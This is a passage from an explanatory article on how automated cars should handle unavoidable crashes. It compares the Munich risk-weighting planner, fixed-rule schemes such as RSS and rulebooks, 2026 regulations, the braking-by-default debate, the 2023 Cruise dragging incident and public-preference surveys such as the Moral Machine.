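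Geisslinger shows the effect of a maximum acceptable risk with a car stuck behind a slow scooter on a country road, with lorries coming the other way. Without a maximum, the cost function weighs risk against lost speed, so the car accepts more risk the further it falls below its target speed, and it eventually overtakes. With the maximum set at one in ten million, the same software stays behind the scooter, even without a rule about overtaking. Choosing the maximum is a political question as much as a technical one. A companion paper, *Maximum acceptable risk as criterion for decision making* (2023), approaches it by comparing automated cars with other means of transport and considering the ethical and psychological effects that influence acceptance.

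The third step gives each remaining trajectory a cost, and in the fourth the car starts to follow the cheapest. For n road users with risks R₁ to Rₙ, the risk part of the cost has four terms:

Total risk: J_B = (R₁ + … + Rₙ) / n

Equality: J_E = the average difference in risk between every possible pair of road users

Worst-off: J_M = (the largest H)^γ

Responsibility: J_R = r₁R₁ + … + rₙRₙ

The B stands for the Bayes principle, the designers' name for minimising total risk. The worst-off term looks only at the greatest possible harm, however unlikely it is. The designers trace it to the philosopher John Rawls, who also imagined people choosing rules without knowing their own position, but thought they would protect themselves against the worst one. In the responsibility term, each r runs from 0 up to, but not including, 1 and states how far that person is to blame for the danger. The full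 formula in Geisslinger's thesis is

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − (w_B / n) J_R

where each w is an ethical weight. The designers combined several terms because each can choose badly when used alone. The thesis illustrates this with three invented choices between two options:

| Term used alone | Option it picks | Option it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk | One person has a 50% chance of harm 1.0, the other is safe | Both have a 50% chance of harm 0.6 |
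| Equality | Both are certain to suffer harm 1.0 | One has a 10% chance of harm 0.1, the other is safe |
| Worst-off | Both are certain to be hurt, at harms of 0.6 and 0.5 | Both have a 50% chance of harm 1.0 |

### The pedestrian and the cyclist again

Suppose both trajectories in the example exceed the maximum acceptable risk, so only the risk terms count. Leaving responsibility aside for now, suppose also that the other three terms each have a weight of 1 and that the passenger's possible harm is less than the cyclist's 0.4. If the car brakes, the risk is 0.09 to the pedestrian and 0 to the cyclist and the passenger. If it swerves, the risk is 0 to the pedestrian, 0.06 to the cyclist and 0.01 to the passenger.

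| Term | Braking | Swerving | Lower cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk | 0.0300 | 0.0233 | Swerving |
| Equality | 0.0600 | 0.0400 | Swerving |
| Worst-off, exponent γ = 3 | 0.0010 | 0.0640 | Braking |
| Sum with γ = 3 | 0.0910 | 0.1273 | Braking |
| Worst-off, exponent γ = 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0256 | Braking |
| Sum with γ = 4 | 0.0901 | 0.0889 | Swerving |

The terms for total risk and equality favour swerving, while the worst-off term favours braking because a collision with the cyclist would be more severe. A larger exponent γ weakens the worst-off term, since raising a number below 1 to a higher power makes it smaller. When γ goes from 3 to 4, the car switches from braking to swerving.

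The exponent γ has no moral justification of its own. Harm figures are much larger than risk figures, which include small probabilities, so without the exponent the worst-off term would far outweigh the others. The thesis describes setting γ empirically, to bring the term's average size into a range similar to theirs. In this example, that technical adjustment determines whether the car endangers the pedestrian or the cyclist.

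The decision can also depend on people it does not affect. Suppose γ stays at 4 and there is also a bystander on the far pavement, whose risk is zero whatever the car does. The average risk and the average difference both shrink because they now cover more people, but the worst-off term stays the same. Braking then scores 0.0676 and swerving 0.0748, so the car brakes, as the option with the lower score. The designers averaged the first two terms so that the number of road users would not upset the balance between principles, but the balance still shifts because the worst-off term is not an average.

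How the car's own risk is counted also affects its decision. Because the car can collide with everybody, Geisslinger enters its risk separately for each possible collision partner to avoid overstating the danger to it. In the example, this adds a fourth risk of zero, as the bystander did, so the car brakes at γ = 4 and swerves only at γ = 5 or higher.

### Discounting the risk of whoever is to blame

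The responsibility term has a minus sign, so it reduces the penalty for endangering somebody who caused the danger. The planner works out the area that each road user could reach within the traffic rules and the laws of physics. If a possible collision lies outside that area, the planner treats the road user as responsible for it. It also assigns drivers a small responsibility whatever they do, because their vehicles are heavy and bring more danger into traffic.

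In the original example with three people and γ at 4, say the pedestrian stepped out illegally and her r is 0.5. The planner then subtracts 0.5 × 0.09 / 3 = 0.015 from the cost of braking, which falls to 0.075, while the cost of swerving stays at 0.089. Because the pedestrian's risk now counts for less, the term pushes the car towards braking in a straight line, and so towards hitting her. The original costs are so close that any r above about 0.04 would reverse the choice.

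One argument for discounting the risk to the person who created the danger is that the cyclist did nothing wrong, so it seems unfair to move the danger to her. Geisslinger and colleagues also worry that pedestrians will learn to walk out in front of automated cars because they know the cars will stop, and they hope the discount will discourage this. The deterrent seems weak, since few pedestrians will know how a cost function discounts their risk, and a child who runs into the road isn't calculating risks.

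The planner also lacks information it would need to judge blame. The designers acknowledge that the car cannot tell a careless pedestrian from one who is running for his life. The thesis adds the case of a driver who breaks a rule to avoid a third vehicle that the car cannot see. It also concedes that people may regard the term as a punishment and leaves the values of r for different offences to future research.

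In the preprint, Geisslinger and colleagues subtract w_B J_R without dividing it by the number of road users, n, and state that this prevents the planner from ever seeking to increase a responsible person's risk. But with three people and an r of 0.5, the total-risk and responsibility terms for braking would come to 0.03 − 0.045 = −0.015, and a greater danger to the pedestrian would lower that part of the cost. The thesis discusses this problem and corrects it by dividing by n, so that a responsible person's risk always keeps some positive weight.

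### What happened in 2,000 simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner with equal weights and found that, compared with a selfish planner, it moved risk from vulnerable road users to the car. In his thesis, Geisslinger replaced the equal weights with weights from an online survey. The survey asked people to choose nine times between two ways of dividing risk between two strangers, and each answer narrowed the range of weights that person could hold. Across 247 participants, the average weights were 0.53 for total risk, 0.35 for the worst-off and 0.12 for equality. For 81% of participants, some set of weights could reproduce all nine answers, compared with about 7% for random answers, so the three terms captured much of what people had in mind. Most participants were men in their twenties, and the sample was heavily skewed towards Germany, so the weights do not represent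 the public's views.

The scenarios come from CommonRoad, a public collection of driving problems. The table gives the total harm from all simulated crashes. Because H is the probability of a serious injury, the figures are roughly the expected number of serious injuries across the 2,000 scenarios. "Everyone else" includes vulnerable road users.

| Planner | The car | Everyone else | Vulnerable road users | Total |
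|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| The three combined, survey weights | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish, only the car's risk | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| No risk terms | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

The combined planner cut harm to vulnerable road users by more than half compared with the selfish planner, while harm to the car rose by about 6%. This is the strongest result in favour of the Munich approach. Most of the improvement, however, comes from counting other people's risk at all. A planner that only minimised total risk protected vulnerable road users almost as well as the combined one (1.58 against 1.50) and had the lowest total of any planner. The difference of 0.08 of a serious injury in 2,000 scenarios could easily be chance.

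On its own, the worst-off term led to almost as much harm as ignoring risk altogether, and it left vulnerable road users worse off than the selfish planner did. A planner that ignores probability will accept a likely moderate injury to avoid a remote chance of a severe one, and over many scenarios the likely injuries add up. The equality term protected vulnerable road users best, but it led to much more harm to the people in the car.

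The maximum acceptable risk affected total harm more than the fairness terms did. When Geisslinger added a maximum of one in 100,000 to the combined planner, total harm fell from 15.21 to 12.00, with little change in how the harm was divided. With a stricter maximum of one in a million, total harm rose to 12.73. He attributes the rise to the simulation, in which other vehicles follow fixed paths and can run into a car that slows down.

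Because those paths were fixed, the car had to avoid every collision by itself, which makes some scenarios impossible to solve. The designers also left the responsibility term out of the tests because it would have had no meaning there. The scenarios do not represent ordinary traffic either. Many were built by hand to be dangerous, and the winning planners in a 2023 competition on such scenarios solved only 36% in one phase and 50% in the next. The simulated car followed every planned trajectory perfectly, and the planner's risk estimates accounted only for uncertainty about where others would move, not for mistakes in detecting them.

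The planner's speed is another concern. According to the page for its open-source code, TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*, running all 2,000 scenarios takes about 48 hours with ten parallel processes and a graphics processor. According to the thesis, this involves planning around a million trajectories, so each takes more than a second of processing. A production version would need to be far faster, because the car is meant to replan every 0.1 seconds. It could be, since the current planner is research software that also writes detailed logs. At the time of its announcement, TUM (2023) had tested the planner only in simulation and was preparing road tests on its research vehicle, EDGAR.

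### Changing the balance

Revising a planner can shift harm from one group to another. In *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network*, Wei and Wang (2023) added what they call a utility term to the Munich planner and improved its prediction network. The car then completed 78% of 2,000 CommonRoad scenarios, up from 71%. Total harm fell from 22.35 to 18.16, but harm to vulnerable road users rose slightly, from 3.11 to 3.45.

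The new term is supposed to apply only when total risk exceeds a reference value. As printed, that value is the total divided by the number of risks, so the total always exceeds it when there is more than one risk, and the term in effect counts total risk a second time. The result fits this reading, since more weight on the total leaves less for how risk is shared, and Wei and Wang suggest that the weight on the new term may be the cause. But they changed the predictions at the same time, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two changes. Their run of the original planner also produced about 50% more harm than the version in Geisslinger's thesis, which suggests that the absolute figures depend heavily on the settings.

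Li and Okhrin (2025) also use collision probability and harm, but they apply them as a penalty when training a driving program by trial and error, instead of computing them for each candidate trajectory while the car is driving.

### Do the principles belong together?

A more basic objection is to adding ethical principles together. Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the Munich planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, which appeared in the journal that had published the planner. According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026), Kirchmair and Paulo object that the planner takes some principles out of context and that the principles directly oppose each other in certain scenarios.

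The worst-off term illustrates the problem of context. Rawls proposed his principle for the basic institutions of a society, such as its constitution and economy, which shape people's prospects over a whole life. He was not describing how to choose between two collisions, and the person with the most to lose in one swerve may be among the best-off people in the city. His argument may still apply to collisions, but anyone who borrows the formula has to show that it does.

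The principles conflict in the example above, where one term favours braking and two favour swerving. They also conflict in the simulations, where Geisslinger found that in some scenarios the trajectories favoured by any two of the three terms were more than 10 m apart after 2 seconds. Medical ethicists have had a similar dispute for decades. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress proposed settling hard cases by weighing four principles, and Bernard Gert and his co-authors replied that a list of principles without a theory behind it cannot determine what to do when they conflict. Kirchmair and Paulo cite both sides.

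The Munich group does not seem to have published a direct reply, but the thesis contains the material for one. It argues for combining the principles because they conflict, so that each can correct the others' worst mistakes. It also claims only to improve on planners that ignore ethics, and describes itself as a first suggestion. This is a fair defence of the planner as engineering, since a planner with no stated weights still has implicit ones, but it does not rebut the objection. A weighted sum settles every conflict through its weights, and the four principles do not determine what those weights should be. Strict rankings of rules avoid the need for weights by giving one principle absolute priority over another, but this creates other difficulties.

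### Risk from each road user's side

Tolksdorf and colleagues raise a different objection, that planners estimate everyone's risk from the information available to the automated car. For example, an automated car might overtake a slower car through the other driver's blind spot and then cut in. Its planner has the intended path, so it rates the manoeuvre as safe. The other driver has not seen the car coming and may react badly. Two people in the same situation can therefore face different risks because they have different information, as well as because one would be hurt more.

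They are right that the Munich planner leaves out how uncertain other people are about what the car will do, but they overstate when they say it also ignores the difference in injury. Its harm formula gives a pedestrian a much higher figure than the people in the car that hits her.

Tolksdorf and colleagues built a planner that can minimise any of three costs. The egoistic cost is the average risk that others pose to the car, judged from the car's position. The altruistic cost is the average risk that the car poses to others, judged from theirs. The collective cost is the mean of the two. For the altruistic and collective costs, the car assumes that others expect it to follow its planned trajectory, within a margin of uncertainty. The wider the margin, the more room the car needs to leave them.

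The tests used 683 CommonRoad scenarios, of which 547 were T-junctions, 71 were merges and 65 came from recordings of an American motorway. Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective one raised the risk cost to the car by 7 to 9% and lowered it for each of the other road users by 8 to 22%, depending on how uncertain the others were. In one T-junction scenario, the egoistic car turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle, whereas the collective one let it pass first. The altruistic planner did worst overall because it put the car at much more risk without consistently making others much safer than the collective planner did.

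It is hardly surprising that a planner lowers other people's risk once its formula includes that risk. The more informative finding is that the car had to give up relatively little, although the results are percentages of different starting amounts and so do not show how much risk shifted. They also measure the quantity that the planner minimises, not injuries. Other vehicles did not react to the car, which is a limitation in a study about what other drivers expect. The researchers also set other people's uncertainty by hand, at one of three levels shared by everyone in a scene, because there are still very few models of how other people predict a car's movements.

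How the car should use such a model is an ethical question. In one merging scenario, the collective planner accelerated into a narrow gap when it assumed that the other drivers were fairly sure what it would do, and waited for a larger gap when it assumed they were not. Tolksdorf and colleagues regard this as considerate driving. It is considerate to drivers who have not noticed the car, but it leaves attentive drivers with less space because they are paying attention. Similarly, a car that minimizes harm would hit a motorcyclist with a helmet rather than one without, because the helmet makes serious injury less likely.

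## The view that the machine should follow fixed rules and brake by default

A planner that weighs everyone's risk needs good estimates and weights that people agree on, and its choice can change when a designer adjusts an exponent in its formula. Some engineers and lawyers conclude that a car should not compare people's risks in an emergency at all. They want it to follow rules written in advance, such as always leaving enough room to stop, and to brake in its lane if something goes wrong anyway.

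Fixed rules are easier to check. An inspector can tell from a recording whether a car kept its distance, whereas checking that it minimised expected harm means recalculating collisions that never happened. Rules also make the car predictable. A cyclist next to a car that always brakes in its lane knows that it won't swerve into her. Supporters add that a rule-following car does not have to weigh one life against another, but this advantage is easy to overstate because writing the rules also involves choices about risk.

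### A formula for keeping a safe distance

The best-known set of rules is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driving-technology company Mobileye published in 2017. It starts from five principles that a driving instructor might teach: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, take care where you can't see, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another. RSS then turns these into formulas. The minimum distance behind another car is

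d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

Here v_r is the speed of the rear car, v_f the speed of the front car and ρ the rear car's response time. The formula assumes that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, at a rate B. Before the rear car responds, it covers v_r ρ, plus a little more in case it is accelerating at a rate a. It then brakes at a rate b, the least braking it commits to. The last term subtracts the distance the front car covers while stopping. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

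Suppose both cars are travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The safe distance is then 6.9 + 0.3 + 27.7 − 12.1, or about 23 m. If the gap shrinks below that, the rear car must brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is long enough again. A car that starts at a safe distance and always responds this way cannot hit the car in front, as long as the assumptions hold.

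If the designer assumes that the rear car will brake at 8 m/s² instead of 4, the required gap falls from 23 m to 9 m. The car then fits better into dense traffic, but it relies on emergency stops that a lorry behind it may be unable to match. Choosing the braking rate b therefore means balancing the safety of some people against the convenience or safety of others, much as choosing an ethical weight does. The standard IEEE 2846, published in 2022, lists the assumptions that such safety models should make about other road users, but it does not set their values.

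The principle about poor visibility applies to the earlier example, in which a pedestrian steps out 15 m ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. With a response time of 0.5 s and braking at 4 m/s², a car can stop within 15 m only if its speed is 33 km/h or less. A car that followed the principle would have slowed before she appeared. However, if parked vans could hide someone until she was 5 m away, the limit would be 17 km/h, which few passengers would accept on every street with parked cars. RSS avoids such a low limit by requiring the car to prepare only for behaviour it can reasonably expect, so someone has to decide what is reasonable.

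RSS is designed to ensure that a car does not cause a collision. The car may still crash if another driver breaks the rules, but it would not be to blame.

### Ranking the rules

Rules can conflict. A car that must stay in its lane and must not hit a fallen branch may have to break one of these rules. In 2019, Andrea Censi and colleagues, then at the self-driving car company nuTonomy, proposed a system for such cases called rulebooks. Each rule gives every trajectory a score for how badly it breaks that rule, and the designers rank the rules by priority. In the simplest version, the planner compares trajectories by the top rule and moves to the next rule down only when they tie.

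If avoiding injury ranks above avoiding property damage, preventing damage can never justify extra danger to a person, however great the damage. A weighted sum does not guarantee this, because a large enough reduction in one term can outweigh an increase in any other. A ranking can also be easier to discuss in public, since people who cannot say whether a weight should be 0.35 or 0.53 may still agree that safety comes before punctuality.

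The order of the principles still determines who is put in danger. In the last version of the pedestrian and cyclist example, the total risk was 0.09 for braking and 0.07 for swerving. The car brakes if "do not endanger someone who was safe" ranks above "minimise total risk", and swerves if the order is reversed. When designers rank one principle above another, they give the higher one a weight that nothing below it can overcome.

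Strict priority also has a technical problem, which is that risk estimates almost never tie exactly. If one trajectory is safer by one in a billion, the top rule decides and the others might as well not exist. The car might wait indefinitely behind a parked van because passing it is very slightly riskier. An obvious remedy is to treat small differences as ties, but this can make the planner go round in circles. Suppose that differences of less than 10 in a million count as ties, and that the car can choose between three ways of dealing with the van:

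| Trajectory | Risk of injuring someone | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 in a million | 20 s |
| Pass slowly | 6 in a million | 10 s |
| Pass at normal speed | 12 in a million | none |

Waiting and passing slowly tie on risk, so passing slowly ranks higher because it is quicker. Passing slowly and passing at normal speed also tie on risk, so normal speed ranks higher for the same reason. But passing at normal speed is riskier than waiting by 12 in a million, which is too much to count as a tie, so waiting ranks above it and every option ranks below another.

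Designers can prevent this by sorting risks into fixed bands and treating all risks within a band as equal. The width of the bands then determines how much risk the car may take to save time. The Munich planner's maximum acceptable risk involves the same kind of choice.

### Keeping a safe stop in reserve

Other engineers use rules to limit a planner rather than replace it. Christian Pek, Matthias Althoff and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich developed a method that works with any planner, including a trained network that nobody can fully inspect. When the planner proposes a trajectory, separate software calculates every position that other road users could legally reach in the next few seconds. It then looks for an emergency trajectory that branches from the proposed one, avoids all those positions and ends in a safe state, such as standing still.

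The car follows the next part of the proposed trajectory only if the software finds such an emergency trajectory in time. Otherwise, the car follows the emergency trajectory that the software verified in the previous cycle. The car therefore always has a safe trajectory already checked, which is useful because it may have too little time to compute one during an emergency.

This guarantee also depends on assumptions, and it does not cover a pedestrian who steps out illegally before the software has allowed for it. Allowing for every illegal movement would leave the car hardly any room to drive, because on a narrow street almost anybody could jump in front of it. Pek and colleagues partly address this by widening the set of possible positions for a road user once the software detects that road user breaking a rule, but that may be too late in the example with 15 m to spare.

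### The law in late 2026

Existing law contains both specific rules and general standards. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive on motorways and similar roads while a person stays ready to take over. As Hölzer summarises it, the car may swerve to avoid an imminent collision only under three conditions:

- Swerving is at least as safe for the occupants and other road users as braking.
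- It does not cause a collision with another vehicle or road user in the car's predicted path.
- It does not force a vehicle in the target lane to brake so hard that its driver cannot manage it.

The regulation does not apply to streets with pedestrians and cyclists, but under the same conditions the car in the running example would probably have to brake, because swerving has a 15% chance of hitting the cyclist. This holds even though braking has the higher total risk. If the next lane were empty, the car could swerve. The conditions permit swerving into free space and largely forbid moving the danger to someone else, but they do not specify how small the chance of a collision must be.

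Germany's 2021 Act on autonomous driving applies to Level 4 vehicles, such as robotaxis. According to Hölzer, it requires an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If harm is unavoidable, the system must give the highest priority to protecting human life. If it cannot avoid endangering one person or another, it must not weigh them by personal characteristics such as age or sex.

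This ranking of rules in statute form settles some questions clearly. A car must hit a parked van to avoid hitting a person, and it may not prefer a younger person to an older one. As summarised, the requirements do not settle how to compare one life with several, or a probable injury with a small chance of death. Hölzer raises how to weigh probabilities and how to compare injuries as questions that legislation has to answer.

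Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a performance standard by requiring the government to write safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The Act does not specify what such a driver would do with one second to choose between hitting a pedestrian and hitting a cyclist. Gardner noted in *UN automated driving regulation* (July 2026) that Britain still had to develop secondary legislation, guidance and approval procedures to put the Act into effect.

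On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved what *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. An automated driving system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and must not create unreasonable risk. According to Gardner, manufacturers have to show this with a safety case, a structured argument supported by simulations, track tests and data from real roads. He calls this a shift away from prescriptive rules, so the regulations give only limited support to the view that fixed rules should govern a car's behaviour.

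The approved text exists in two versions, because countries belong to two different treaties:

| Version | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185, under the 1958 agreement | Not yet in force. Countries can object until the end of January 2027. |
| Global Technical Regulation No. 26, under the 1998 agreement | Established. Each country decides whether to put it into national law. |

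Under the United Nations notice of 30 July (2026), Regulation 185 will count as adopted and take effect unless more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months. The United States belongs to the 1998 agreement. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that members are expected to start incorporating all or part of a global regulation, but may decline if they explain why in writing. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the motoring federation FIA welcomed the two regulations as the beginning of a framework that will need further refinement.

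A specific rule can be very strict when the machine moves slowly. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) requires cars that park themselves to avoid every collision with a person or object in their path in the direction of travel, and it limits them to 30 km/h. A car can stop within a few metres at such speeds, so engineers have a realistic chance of meeting the requirement, which they would not have at 50 km/h.

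### Hölzer's case for braking

Hölzer (2025) goes further than these laws and argues that braking "must be the default response" when a crash is imminent. He is responding to Kirchmair and Paulo's book *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, which discusses when a car may turn towards a smaller group of people to save a larger one.

Hölzer's main argument is that the results of a swerve are too hard to foresee. Both the UN conditions and the German Act aim to reduce harm, and a manoeuvre can be justified on that ground only if its results are sufficiently foreseeable. A swerving car enters space where people may react unpredictably, including people its sensors have missed. If it leaves the road, it may also lose grip, roll over or hit an obstacle. Hölzer concludes that until cars can manage these uncertainties, they should brake.

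He considers the objection that Regulation 157 and the German Act cover different kinds of vehicles, since a person must be ready to take over in one kind but not the other. He thinks the difference hardly matters in an emergency, because a request to take over a moment before impact is useless and the car has to decide either way.

Hölzer also argues that braking is fairer. Such dilemmas usually arise because someone has broken a traffic rule, and he finds it questionable to weigh the lives of people who obeyed the law against those who caused the danger. The Munich planner can give less weight to the risk to whoever is to blame, but a car that brakes by default protects the cyclist in the next lane without assigning blame. This works less well when the person in front of the car has done nothing wrong, such as when another vehicle has pushed her into the road.

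Finally, Hölzer points out that philosophers have not agreed on why redirecting a danger might be permissible. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1985 that a bystander may divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but abandoned that view in 2008. Hölzer takes this disagreement as a reason not to program cars to redirect danger. But programming a car to always brake also takes a position in the debate, because it assumes the car should not redirect danger even when that would save more people.

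Hölzer wrote the article as a doctoral candidate at Hamburg University of Technology and states that the views are his own, not necessarily those of his employer, Mercedes-Benz. A car that brakes by default is probably easier for a manufacturer to build, certify and defend in court than one that chooses whom to endanger, so his employer has an interest in the conclusion, which is a reason to examine the argument carefully but not to reject it.

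Hölzer's argument is weakest where it assumes that reducing uncertainty reduces harm. He describes braking as the most effective way to reduce risk because it "minimises uncertainty". But if a pedestrian is too close for the car to stop, braking can make a severe collision almost certain, and a certain collision can be worse than an uncertain one. Braking can also endanger people behind the car, as the rear-end crashes of Uber's test vehicles suggest. His argument is convincing when the car lacks information about the next lane, but much weaker when it has good evidence that the lane is empty.

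### When steering works and braking does not

A rule that only ever allowed braking would give up the most at higher speeds. If a car travelling at v m/s has tyres that can provide 8 m/s² of acceleration in any direction, it needs v²/16 metres to stop, which amounts to v/16 seconds of warning. To move 2 m sideways, it needs √(2 × 2 / 8), or about 0.7 s, whatever its speed. These figures ignore response time and the need to straighten up afterwards. Below about 41 km/h, the car needs less warning to stop than to steer round the obstacle. At 72 km/h, it needs 1.25 s to stop but still only 0.7 s to steer round.

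Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026), in *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested this in 1,880 simulations of a T-junction where a lorry blocks the road. They varied the speed, road grip and time to collision, which is the time left before impact if nobody changes speed or direction. Their planner searches many possible paths for one that gets past the lorry, and keeps others that stop the car or soften the impact. Some manoeuvres are ordinary swerves, while others let the car drift, as a rally driver might.

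The comparison with braking rests on 1,165 of these simulations, all on a dry road, at speeds from 30 to 72 km/h. Steering strategies avoided 81% of collisions, against 45% for braking alone. The mean impact speed fell from 18.9 km/h with braking to 9.0 km/h with the best steering strategy. The benefit depended on how much time was left:

| Time to collision | Success with braking alone | Success with steering |
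|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.7 s | 15% | 26 to 27% |
| 0.7 to 1.3 s | 47% | 77 to 80% |
| More than 1.3 s | 87% | 100% |

Steering helped most when the car had about a second. With 0.7 s or less, most collisions were unavoidable whatever the car did.

The size of the advantage is uncertain because the published figures do not fully agree. Weighted by the number of simulations in each row, the success rates in the table average about 70% for steering and 50% for braking, a gap of 20 percentage points instead of 36. The simulated braking also seems weak. By Arab and colleagues' stopping formula, a car at 72 km/h on a dry road needs a time to collision of only about 1.0 s, so braking should have succeeded whenever the car had more than 1.3 s, but it succeeded in 87% of those cases. Stronger brakes in the simulation would have narrowed the gap.

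Even with perfect figures, simulations of a single junction could show only that steering sometimes avoids a crash that braking cannot, not how often this happens on real roads. Arab and colleagues spread their simulations over a grid of speeds and times, without regard to how common each combination is in traffic. They also found that the junction itself affected the results. The car could soften a crash it could not avoid in only 1.9% of the dry-road simulations, because wherever there was room to brake there was usually room to steer. Results could differ on a narrower road. In eight extra tests of the passage width, steering past the lorry always worked when the gap was wide and never when it was narrow, while braking still succeeded in half of the narrow cases.

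The tests also left out Hölzer's main concern, because Arab and colleagues assumed that the sensors locate everything correctly and did not vary whether someone was in the gap. Their result covers getting past a lorry into free space, not choosing between a pedestrian and a cyclist. They also have an interest in the outcome, since Arab is named on a patent application for a system that avoids hazards with agile manoeuvres.

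The two positions are closer than they appear from the figures. Regulation 157 already permits a swerve that is at least as safe as braking and endangers nobody else, and the fifth principle of RSS requires a car to avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another. The simulations support such an exception, and Hölzer accepts that his argument holds only while cars cannot predict the results of swerving well enough. The remaining dispute is about how sure the car must be that the gap is empty. Requiring near-certainty would rule out many swerves that would have succeeded, but a looser requirement would sometimes send the car into a cyclist it had not detected.

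### San Francisco, 2 October 2023

A rule can also do harm after the car has braked. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi braked, ran her over and stopped. It then pulled towards the side of the road with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to about 7 mph (11 km/h). She was seriously injured.

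Cruise's software was designed to move the car out of traffic after some collisions, which makes sense after a minor scrape in a busy lane. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash for the company's lawyers, found that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, for which pulling over was the programmed response, and did not recognise that someone was under the car. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless operation later that month.

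A human driver would probably have known that she had hit someone and got out to look before moving the car. Cruise's rule did not require the car to check whether it was safe to move. The dragging began after the car had stopped, so the crash is not evidence against braking by default. It does show that a standard response works only if the software recognizes when to use it.

The usual legal definition of a safe state would not have prevented this. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines a "minimal risk condition" as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. A car parked at the kerb fits this definition better than one stopped in a traffic lane, and the definition does not mention anyone who may already be under the car. The European Commission's 2026 rules for self-parking cars are more cautious, requiring the car to go directly into a minimal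 risk condition when it detects that it has been damaged. However, the car still has to detect the damage, and a person's body may cause little.

### The rule-makers' reply

Defenders of rules can answer that Cruise had a bad rule, and that bad rules can be found and replaced. In November 2023 the company recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay still after a collision like this one. Investigators could identify the faulty response because someone had written it down. With an end-to-end model, the cause might have been harder to find. According to the regulatory tracker GlobalAutoRegs, a paper that Japan presented to UN negotiators in October 2026 lists these concerns about end-to-end systems: their decisions offer limited insight, their behaviour is hard to reproduce, and the cause of an accident is difficult to establish.

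In *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, Tsipursky (2026) argues that manufacturers should identify in advance the situations in which ordinary driving rules may conflict with emergency instructions or with the safety of people outside the car. They would then have to demonstrate what the car does in each situation and when its confidence drops. A test in which a dummy ends up under a stationary car could have exposed the fault in Cruise's software. Tsipursky also wants firm limits on what remote staff can tell a car to do.

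This reply is persuasive for situations that someone has thought of, and regulators are still working through those. GlobalAutoRegs lists a British paper from September 2026 on open questions about the UN's version of the minimal risk condition, including what should happen after a car enters it because of a collision. NHTSA has listed behaviour after a crash as a possible chapter in its updated voluntary guidance and is taking comments on the guidance until July 2027.

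New rules also need exceptions. Staying still was right for the woman in San Francisco, but would be wrong for a car stopped on a railway crossing or next to a fire. According to Tsipursky, NHTSA warned in July 2026 of a pattern of driverless cars getting in the way of police and other emergency workers. A car that stays still after any contact could block an ambulance on its way to the person it hit, so the rule about staying still needs another rule about when to move.

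## The view that the machine should do what the public would choose

In the approaches described so far, engineers, companies and regulators decide how much a cyclist's risk counts, or when a car may move after a crash. Another view is that these decisions belong to everyone who shares the road with the machine, and that surveys and experiments can reveal what those people would choose.

### Why ask the public

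Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, give two reasons for this view. First, engineers and ethicists alone should not settle a question that affects everyone. Second, if people reject the principles built into automated cars, they will refuse to buy the cars or tolerate them on the road, and any gain in safety will be lost.

Moral philosophers don't agree on an alternative either. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, illustrate this with the trolley problem, where diverting a trolley would kill one person instead of five. Utilitarians require the diversion because it saves more lives, and some philosophers who put duties first forbid it. A strict egalitarian would presumably toss a coin, which gives all six people the same 50% chance of survival. A government that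 programs cars according to one of these theories may be choosing the one that suits its existing opinions.

People want different things as citizens and as customers, which complicates the practical argument. *Ethical issues in focus by the autonomous vehicles industry* (Martinho, Herber and colleagues, 2021) describes studies in which people approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers for the greater good and wanted others to buy them, but for themselves preferred cars that protect passengers regardless of the consequences. A manufacturer cannot satisfy both preferences with one set of weights.

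### Forty million decisions

The largest attempt to measure public preferences is the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened in June 2016. Visitors saw drawings of a car certain to kill people or pets and clicked on the outcome they preferred. In one drawing, the brakes have failed. If the car stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against a red signal. If it swerves, it kills the man, woman and boy riding in it.

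Each session contained 13 such dilemmas, 12 of them selected from about 26 million possible combinations. The dilemmas varied in nine factors, including the number of people, their age, and whether they were crossing legally. Awad and colleagues collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

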